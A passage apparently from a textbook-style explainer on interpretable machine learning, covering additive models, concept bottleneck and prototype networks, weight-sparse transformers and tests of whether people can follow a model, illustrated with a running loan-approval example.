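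That rise in income lowers the total by 0.5 for every applicant, regardless of payment record. In the loan tree, income mattered only for applicants with two or more late payments. A sum of curves cannot represent that dependence. It also cannot represent the seasonal loans, and neither can a point score.

The restriction is on the model's form, so the curves can be intricate. Even simple curves can combine into a complex model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that an additive model with stepped curves can be rewritten as a decision tree that tests one feature per level. For the lender's twelve steps, that tree could need 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 leaves.

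Even a one-variable curve can be hard to read if it is intricate. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading such curves, using 144 unlabeled plots. The number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. A lender who wants a readable model should therefore limit the peaks and troughs in each curve as well as the number of curves.

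### Training the curves

One way to impose the restriction is to use boosted trees with only one test each. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by earlier trees, and the trees that test the same feature add up to a stepped curve. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, turned the boosting package XGBoost into an additive model by limiting its trees to a depth of one.

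Ordinary boosting picks the most useful feature at every step. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a Microsoft software package, instead takes the features in turn. For the loan data, it would work like this:

1. Predict a 20% risk for every borrower.
2. Train a small tree on late payments alone. Half of the borrowers with two or more late payments defaulted, so their predicted risk is too low. Only 10% of the others did, so theirs is too high. Add a small fraction of the correction to the late-payments curve.
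3. Do the same for income, using the errors that remain, and then for the debt ratio.
4. Return to late payments and repeat the cycle until the predictions stop improving on loans set aside for checking.

Because each correction is tiny, the order of the features makes no real difference. But since February 2024, the software has by default mixed in steps that pick the most useful feature. InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that these steps can change the curves, though they may improve accuracy. A lender who updates the software could get different explanations from the same loans.

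Neural additive models use a separate neural network for each feature and add up the outputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, trained all the networks together, so each one adjusts to what the others contribute. One of their designs has about 6,400 weights and constants per feature, but users don't have to read them, because each network has a single input and a plot of its output against that input shows exactly what it does.

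### Adding pairs of features

If income matters more for people with late payments, the lender can add a term that depends on both features:

$$\text{total} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{\text{chosen pairs}} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A pair term appears as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. One pair term would be enough to represent the seasonal loans.

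Each pair added to the model gives users another heat map to read. A model with 30 features has 30 curves but up to 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs. Training therefore usually fits the curves first, ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps only the best. By default, the explainable boosting machine keeps three pairs per feature when it predicts categories, which means 90 heat maps for 30 features. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* advises users to choose the number of pairs with readability in mind and to drop the less important ones. For predicting quantities, it reports that 25 to 50 pairs per feature gives the best accuracy on average, which would mean keeping all 435 pairs in a model with 30 features.

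Pair terms also make the single curves harder to interpret. If the model has a heat map for late payments and income, the late-payments curve no longer gives the full contribution of late payments. There is also more than one way to divide the effect between the curve and the heat map. The software could add 0.3 to the curve at three late payments and subtract 0.3 from the whole matching row of the heat map without changing any prediction. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the usual remedy, called purification, which moves everything that a single feature can account for into that feature's curve.

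Some pairs are not worth adding. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) treats the model without pairs as the default and uses a statistical test to decide whether the data justify adding them. According to the paper, a spurious pair can make a model both less accurate and harder to interpret.

### Monotonicity

The lender's late-payments curve falls from 1.6 at four late payments to 1.2 at five or more, so an applicant with four late payments could lower her predicted risk by paying late again. If 30 training borrowers had four late payments and only ten had more, the dip is probably due to chance.

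A monotonicity constraint prevents this by requiring a curve only to rise or only to fall. The lender can also repair the curve after training by using isotonic regression to find the closest curve that never falls. Here it would replace both values with their weighted average, (30 × 1.6 + 10 × 1.2)/40 = 1.5.

InterpretML recommends repairing the curve after training. If the lender imposes the constraint during training, boosting may recreate the dip through a correlated feature, such as the number of reminder letters, where people are unlikely to look for it. The repair changes only one curve, so a lender who wants to guarantee that the constraint holds for late payments must also leave out every pair term that includes them.

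Constraints on a curve's shape should be based on knowledge of the subject. More late payments should not lower a borrower's predicted risk, but a patient's risk can be high when the heart rate is either very low or very high. Forcing the heart rate curve to rise throughout would leave the danger of a very low heart rate out of the model.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and uses one of its data sets. The data set covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and records 46 features for each, including age, medical history, laboratory tests and chest X-rays.

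Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to a 2017 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers asked the doctors about this pattern. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

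A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that caused the pattern. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they didn't know what similar patterns the networks might also have learned. For instance, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, the networks might have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

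Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 single-feature terms and ten pairwise terms, out of 1,035 possible pairs. It was slightly more accurate than the logistic regression and the black boxes they tried on the same data. The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. The researchers could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They had centred every term on an average of zero, so deleting one would not shift the predictions overall.

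The plots also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and proposed removing or editing those terms if further investigation confirmed it.

The case shows that readable terms help experts find errors, but only with knowledge the experts bring themselves. Doctors questioned the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, and they would probably have missed a misleading curve that matched their expectations. Editing is also partly guesswork, because the hospital records don't show how many asthmatic patients would have died without intensive care, and an experiment to find out would be unethical. *GAM Changer*, a 2021 tool for editing such curves, continuously shows users the effects of each edit and lets them reverse it, but neither feature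 can replace the missing data.

### Following the parts and the whole

A person can easily work through the lender's three curves, so that model is simulatable. The curves also let an auditor quickly answer some questions about the whole policy. To find out whether the model could ever predict default for someone with no late payments, she adds the highest values of the other two curves: −1.4 − 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 0.4, or a risk of 60%. It could, if the applicant is poor and has heavy debts. In a tree, she would have to check every branch that an applicant with no late payments could reach.

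The case is weaker for large models. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a model with 4,456 terms. At five seconds per term, working out one prediction by hand would take more than six hours. They called the model surprisingly intelligible because software can sort the terms by their contribution for each patient, and usually fewer than 100 matter. But they displayed only six terms for each patient and acknowledged that these could not fully explain the prediction.

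Such a model is decomposable, but it does not satisfy a definition based on what a person can follow as a whole. Additivity is best treated as one restriction that needs another, on the number of terms. Sparse additive models impose both. Training builds each curve from several basic shapes, each with its own weight, and minimises

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\beta_{j1}^2 + \beta_{j2}^2 + \dots},$$

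where $\beta_{j1}, \beta_{j2}, \dots$ are the weights for feature $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary L1 penalty could remove one shape and leave the feature in the model. This penalty, the group lasso, treats the weights of a curve as a unit, so a weak curve disappears entirely. *Meta Additive Model* (2026) adds automatic weighting to this approach, because the standard training can perform badly when the data do not suit its assumptions.

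Using fewer curves can also hide problems. Chang and colleagues compared the usual explainable boosting machine with a version that always picked the most useful feature and so relied on fewer features. On ProPublica's data about defendants, the sparser version showed little or no effect of race, although other features may have carried the same information. Its average loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though the second figure is unreliable because there were only 31 of them. On census data, the loss rose by 5% overall and by 19% for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. An auditor looking for discrimination may therefore need a model with more curves than an applicant does.

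### When features share an effect

Suppose the lender records monthly pay as well as yearly income, and the two always agree. The applicant's low income adds 0.6 to her total, but training could divide that amount in many ways:

| | Yearly income | Monthly pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature gets everything | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal shares | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Partly cancelling | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

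All three models make the same predictions. In the last, however, the plot for monthly pay suggests that low pay makes borrowers safer.

Statisticians use the term concurvity for the general problem, in which a curve of one feature can replace a combination of curves of the others. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduced it with little loss of accuracy by penalising correlations between the features' contributions during training, which discourages contributions that cancel out. But Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that the choice between identical features is still arbitrary, as it is in a sparse linear model. When they tested the penalty on two correlated features, the contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

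The training method can affect a model's curves as much as the data does. Chang and colleagues used different methods to train several additive models on defendants' records. The models were similarly accurate, but one suggested no racial bias in the data and another suggested a strong bias. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. Comparing them would at least show the lender which curves to distrust.

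### Reading curves as causes

Even a stable curve describes only an association. The pneumonia model predicted which patients would die given the care they received, but the hospital needed to know who would die if it sent them home. Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who only want to predict deaths under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

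The same distinction applies to the lender's income curve. The curve may be accurate for predicting default among people who apply without showing whether a second job would make an applicant more likely to repay. She can use it to work out how the model's prediction for her would change, but learning how her actual chance of repaying would change requires an experiment or well-supported assumptions about what causes default.

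Some patterns come from how people recorded the data. In a set of intensive-care records, Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of oxygen uptake equalled 332. Doctors often had not measured it in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop helps the model predict because many patients with that value were healthier, not because of their oxygen uptake.

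Readers often miss such clues. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted a similar error in census data by changing the age of some high earners to 38. They then gave 11 data scientists either an additive model or post-hoc explanations of a black box. Only four questioned the result. One participant with the additive model saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided it made sense.

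## Restricting neural networks

Neural additive models stay readable by giving each network only one input. Photographs and sentences can't be split up like this, since a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours.

Capping the network's size, as a lender caps the number of leaves in a decision tree, doesn't work either. ResNet-18, a fairly small network for recognising images, needs about 1.8 billion multiplications to process one photograph. A person doing one per second without a break would need 57 years. A network small enough to calculate by hand could not process the whole picture, because a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers.

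Researchers therefore restrict one aspect of the network rather than the whole computation, such as how it behaves, what its last step can use, or how many of its parts are connected. This gives users something short to read, but they need to know which part of the model they are reading.

### Networks that a small tree can imitate

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, left the size of the network alone and penalised the length of the decision tree needed to imitate it. Their method, tree regularisation, has the objective

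$$\min_{W} \; \sum_i \text{loss}\big(y_i, f_W(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $f_W$ is a network with weights $W$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate $\Omega(W)$, the software runs the network on the training cases, trains a tree to reproduce the network's predictions, and takes the tree's average path length.

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the objective would change if each weight moved slightly. The average path length, used here as the penalty, has no useful gradient because it is flat except where it jumps. Suppose the lender's network makes the same predictions as the original three-test loan tree, in which every applicant meets two tests, so the penalty is 2. If training moves a weight slightly, probably no prediction changes, so the tree and the penalty stay the same. If the weight moves far enough, the network might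 stop treating heavily indebted applicants differently. The tree then loses its debt test, and the penalty drops at once to 1.25.

Wu and colleagues replaced the penalty with an estimate that changes smoothly:

1. Save the network's weights at many points during training, and calculate the true average path length for each saved version.
2. Train a small second network to predict the path length from the weights.
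3. Continue training the main network with this prediction as the penalty, since it has a gradient.
4. Calculate some new path lengths from time to time and retrain the second network, because its estimates become unreliable as the weights move away from the saved versions.

The second network needs one input for every weight in the main network, which makes the method awkward for large models. Schaaf and colleagues avoid this by penalising the main network's weights directly, and small trees could also closely imitate the networks they trained.

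In one test, Wu and colleagues used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. When the trees imitating the networks had to be short, tree-regularised networks predicted better than both networks with ordinary weight penalties and trees trained directly on the records. On new cases, the tree's predictions matched its network's roughly 80% of the time for deaths in hospital and just over 90% for the outcome it imitated best.

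A user can follow the tree but not the network. In about one case in five, the prediction of the tree for hospital deaths differs from the network's, so the tree explains a prediction that the network did not make. The hospital could avoid this by using the tree for predictions, but then the network would be only a training aid. If the hospital uses the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, although a better one than usual because training made the network easier to approximate with a tree.

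### Passing the prediction through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, usually a large network, turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "has a striped wing". The other part sees only those scores and makes the prediction, often with a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe several ways to train them. Training both parts together minimises

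$$\text{loss}\big(y, h(g(x))\big) + \lambda \sum_k \text{loss}\big(c_k, g_k(x)\big),$$

where $g$ produces the concept scores, $h$ makes the prediction from them, and $c_k$ is the correct answer for concept $k$. People have to supply those answers for the training data.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the bottleneck model trained with this objective. When they trained the two parts separately, with $h$ learning from the correct concept answers, the error rose to 24.0%. Users can correct a wrong concept in any of these bottleneck models and see the prediction change.

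The difference between 19.9% and 24.0% may overstate the benefit of joint training, because concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Each score is a number between 0 and 1, and its decimals can hold this extra information. Suppose the lender trains a network to read bank statements and score them for "irregular income". If the network gives 0.64 to applicants from one district and 0.61 to similar applicants from another, a clerk will read both as "probably irregular". But the prediction step can use the difference to treat the districts differently. Training the parts together rewards the network for encoding the district in the score whenever the district helps to predict default.

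Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. On images with neither digit, the correct answer to both was always no, so the concepts should have been useless. The model still did clearly better than guessing on those images.

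Leakage is hard to notice because the calculation is correct. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender. Users can then see exactly how much that variable contributed to an output, but its label will still be incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues require the concepts to determine the output, so that, for instance, changing the background of a picture has no effect unless it changes the concepts. A leaky model can meet that condition, but it fails their separate condition that each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user.

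In a concept bottleneck model, users can follow only the step from concept scores to prediction. The network that produces the scores remains a black box, and the short formula that follows it doesn't show what information the scores contain.

### A small tree on top of the concepts

A weighted sum of concepts can be long. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a decision tree. The system uses a camera image to choose a robot arm's next action. ResNet-18, with its weights frozen, turns the image into 512 numbers. A trained layer combines these into scores for 11 to 21 concepts, such as "fridge door open", and the tree uses the scores to pick a skill, such as opening the microwave. The tree can also use the scores from the previous step.

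Wen and colleagues train the concept layer before the tree, by minimising

$$L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda L_{\text{skill}}.$$

The concept loss compares the scores with yes-no labels from GPT-5.1, a commercial model that can read images. The skill loss measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the right skill.

They compared the tree with a sparse linear model that used the same concepts. The completion rate below is the share of the correct skill sequence that the system completed before its first wrong choice.

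| Task | Tests per decision (tree) | Non-zero weights per skill (linear) | Tests in the whole tree | Completion rate (tree) | Completion rate (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 3.2 | 15.7 | 8 | 95% | 100% |
| Heating bread | 3.8 | 19.0 | 13 | 85% | 80% |
| Preparing cola | 4.1 | 17.3 | 18 | 95% | 87% |
| Brewing coffee | 5.8 | 18.7 | 55 | 37% | 18% |

The paths are short, and the tree's choices were better than the linear model's on every task except the easiest. The comparison of lengths somewhat understates the length of the linear model's explanations, because explaining why it selected one skill over another requires the weights for both. Someone checking the whole coffee policy would have to read 55 tests, though, and neither model did very well on the coffee task.

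The tree makes some mistakes easy to locate. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door, but it chose to open it. The path showed that the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's cut-off of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set the score to 1, the tree chose correctly. But the path doesn't show why the score was 0.555. The score is computed from a weighted sum of 512 unnamed features, each the result of an enormous calculation.

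The cut-offs also make leakage possible. In another example, the tree tested whether the score for "cabinet door open" was above 0.29, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the door is open. The skill loss encourages the concept layer to store useful information in such scores, whatever their names. For coffee, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44% to 80% in trees with up to ten levels. For cola, it reduced the best rate from 90% to 75%, and Wen and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the skill loss can distort the concepts. The improvement on coffee might come from better concept scores or from leakage, and the completion rate doesn't show which.

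### Comparing an image with stored examples

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and add up the similarities, so nobody has to name the concepts. A user might learn that the network identified a bird as a cardinal because its head resembled the head in one training photograph and its wing resembled the wing in another.

The original version, ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *This Looks Like That* (2019), minimises

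$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\text{loss}_i + \lambda_1\, d_{\text{own}}(x_i) - \lambda_2\, d_{\text{other}}(x_i)\Big].$$

Here $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance between the closest prototype of the correct class and the part of the image that best matches it, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same distance for the closest prototype of any other class. Training therefore gives each bird at least one good match with its own species and discourages matches with other species. The software then replaces every prototype with the nearest part of a real training image, so that it can show the user a picture of each prototype.

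ProtoViT, from a 2024 paper by Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, applies this to vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches before processing it. A bird's head rarely fits in one square, so a ProtoViT prototype can consist of up to four patches that move relative to one another. A penalty keeps a prototype's patches similar in meaning, and training can drop unneeded ones. On the same 200 bird species, ProtoViT classified about 85% of images correctly, roughly one percentage point more than the same type of transformer without prototypes.

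With ten prototypes per species, as in ProtoPNet, the network has 2,000. Nobody would read them all, but the few strongest matches may account for most of one prediction, and a user can follow how the similarities add up. The user cannot see why two patches score as similar, because the network measures distance between lists of numbers that its hidden layers produce. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice and got a network to match a prototype of a bird's head with a different part of the body. Even in unaltered photographs, two heads may look alike to a user because of their colour but score as similar because of their texture or the lighting.

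### Setting most of the weights to zero

The methods so far add something readable at the end of a network or beside it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the network itself. They trained language models in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. The models are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, and predict the next token (a word or piece of text) in Python code.

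The objective is the usual one for a language model, with a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights:

$$\min_W \; \text{loss}(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|W\|_0 \le k.$$

$\|W\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. Unlike the L1 and count penalties, a limit on $\|W\|_0$ fixes this number in advance. After every training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. The limit starts high and falls over roughly the first half of training, which works better than starting with a sparse network.

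To find out whether this made the models easier to follow, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

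The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double mark. A person can easily follow these steps, which are the model's own computation.

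Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction like this about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence that the circuit is understood than a plausible diagram.

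Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each circuit still took about a day of a researcher's work. They acknowledge that freezing the rest of the network at its average is a fairly weak check, and that their circuits don't fully pass stricter ones. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of its components' 41 connections, so the other 32 do something else. The bracket circuit's components have 283 connections in total. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the models' computation "remain uninterpreted".

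If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but most of the extra weights are zeros that the hardware still has to process. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. The main reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. One common type can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else.

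Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect that they will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also did not manage to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both problems as unsolved. Reading even ten million weights at one per second would take someone 116 days, so the circuit for one task fits the restricted-complexity definition, but the whole model does not.

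### How much of a sparse network people can describe

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe single weights across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is a number that begins with 200". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counts as good if this repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else instead repairs at most 25%.

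On fresh text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, only 0.4% passed. Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in these sparse models have no short description that passes this test, in some cases because the weight has almost no effect to describe.

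Researchers can also limit how many of a network's neurons are active, instead of how many weights it has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to guess whether each neuron would be active in new passages. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

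For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to almost fully reproduce the model's confidence that the next word is "eat". Across 15 other examples, the median was 12. This required a wider network, with eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model needed. The limit also doesn't apply to attention, which remains as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

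Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, reports that pruning made the network's weights more modular but not its computation.

Ordinary networks may be less opaque than people thought. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models trained without such restrictions can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. This seems at odds with Korznikov and colleagues' low score for ordinary neurons, although the methods and models differ. If the finding holds up, restricted training has less of an advantage for understanding individual neurons. A large network would still have too many neurons for users to follow the whole model.

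### The largest restricted language model

The language models that Barbiero and colleagues built to match unrestricted ones had only 5 to 10 million parameters. As of late 2026, the largest language model trained under an interpretability restriction appears to be Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February. It has about 8 billion parameters and is a concept bottleneck model with a bypass for information that the named concepts miss.

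An ordinary transformer does most of the work and produces a list of numbers for each position in the text. Steerling then splits that list into three parts. One is a weighted sum of named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. Another is a weighted sum of a much larger number of concepts that training discovered and nobody named. The rest is a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the score for each possible word splits in the same way:

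$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}.$$

Suppose the word "default" gets a score of 6.0, with named concepts such as "consumer lending" contributing 2.5, unnamed concepts 3.0 and the remainder 0.5. A user would know exactly how much each named concept contributed, and that more than half of the score came from the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

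The training objective combines the usual language-model loss with a loss for wrong concept labels and another that trains the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones leave out. Training also randomly switches off the remainder so the model learns not to depend on it. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, found that larger versions relied more on concepts and less on the remainder for their predictions.

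Soon after the release, a sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Because the word scores are a sum, changing a concept's value changes them by a known amount, which largely answers this version of the objection. But a concept that affects the output can still represent more than its name describes, as in other bottleneck models. In a small study by Madsen and colleagues, people rated how well the names fitted words associated with each concept. Automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The names therefore suit the words, but the model may still store other information under them.

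Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a far better trade-off than weight sparsity offers, mainly because the restriction is much lighter. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters, and the other 96% form a transformer that has not been restricted in size or made readable.

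The gap to the strongest unrestricted models is much wider. Most of their developers don't publish model sizes, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, gives a lower bound. It has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Steerling uses 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of training compute, and by that measure Kimi K2 took about 46 times as much as Steerling. Frontier models have advanced a long way since Kimi K2's release.

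Madsen and colleagues expect that a concept module of the same design would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. That would keep the overhead low, but the readable share of the model would shrink as the model grew. A user could still see which concepts contributed to a word, much as a doctor can see the few largest terms in an additive model with thousands of terms. Following how the model arrived at those concepts would be no easier than in any other large network, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that "the entire model is human-understandable".

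## Testing whether people can follow the model

The lender's limits of 32 leaves and five tests per applicant are based on guesses about how much people can read. The lender can check those guesses by giving the tree to the people who will use it, setting them tasks, and recording how many they get right and how long they take.

### Designing a test

Different readers need different test tasks. A refused applicant has to work out what the tree predicts for a particular case, which researchers call forward simulation. She may also want to know what it would predict if her income rose to 31,000 dollars, which is counterfactual simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits the distinction between the two to a 2020 paper by Hase and Bansal. An auditor could check statements about the whole policy, such as "the tree never predicts default for someone with no late payments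 and a debt ratio of 25%". A loan officer who can overrule the tree should get some cases in which it is badly wrong, to test whether she notices.

An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is mistaken. If the tree predicts default for a borrower who in fact repaid, a participant who answers "repay" is right about the borrower but has not followed the tree. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for networks that identify birds, scores answers this way and also records participants' confidence. With the study's own method, confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale for correct answers and 2.32 for wrong ones. A lender would want a gap like this, because an applicant who misreads the tree is more likely to ask for help if she is unsure of her answer.

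The choice of test cases also affects the score. The original loan tree predicts repayment for 650 of the 800 training loans, so a tester who ignored it and always answered "repay" would score 81%. If half the cases end in "default" and half the changes alter the prediction, a tester who guesses would score only 50%. The lender also needs a comparison group that sees past predictions but not the tree, since people can learn a lot about a model from examples.

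A hundred testers are enough for a rough answer. If 90 of them are right, the share of similar people who would be right is probably between 83% and 95%. Giving ten people ten cases each is much less informative, because someone who misreads the diagram may get all ten wrong.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers have used language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these substitutes can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. A language model might also work through a decision tree with 1,000 leaves without difficulty, but that wouldn't show that an applicant could.

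### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. The lender's own officers would decide applications with the tree's help, and the lender would compare the results with those of officers who had explanations written by a colleague.
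- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks, such as members of the public working out predictions online. It is cheaper and suits general questions, for instance which format people read most accurately when they are short of time.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A measure such as the number of leaves stands in for them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the third level appropriate mainly when experiments with people have already validated the measure or the type of model, but also when a method is at an early stage or experiments on people would be unethical. In practice, researchers often go straight to it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, treats decision trees as simulatable because it limits their depth. This is reasonable if someone has shown that people can follow trees of that depth, which the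 limit alone does not establish.

To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's measured performance in the cells. Researchers could then use statistical methods to look for the factors that make a model easy to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment in a real application. The best-known experiments on simple models are human-grounded, so they fill in very little of it.

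### Working out a prediction by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden units. The training data were invented and had two to five features, labelled a, b, c and so on, so nobody could use outside knowledge.

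Participants first worked out the model's output for one case, then its output after a small change to one feature. They saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the other two models, they got a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum. On the second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

| | Right on the original case | Right after the change | Right on both |
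|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Most researchers would have predicted this ranking. Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable for single cases and that the networks are not. They base this on the changed case, where people using a network did no better than guessing after the results were corrected for the number of tests.

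But doing better than a coin toss is a low standard. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed at random, only about 54% of participants could follow the tree, 27% the regression and 20% the network. The real shares are probably somewhat higher, since some people who understood the method must have made mistakes. Even so, the models were tiny and all the participants had finished high school, so a lender would often be wrong to assume that an applicant can read a flow chart.

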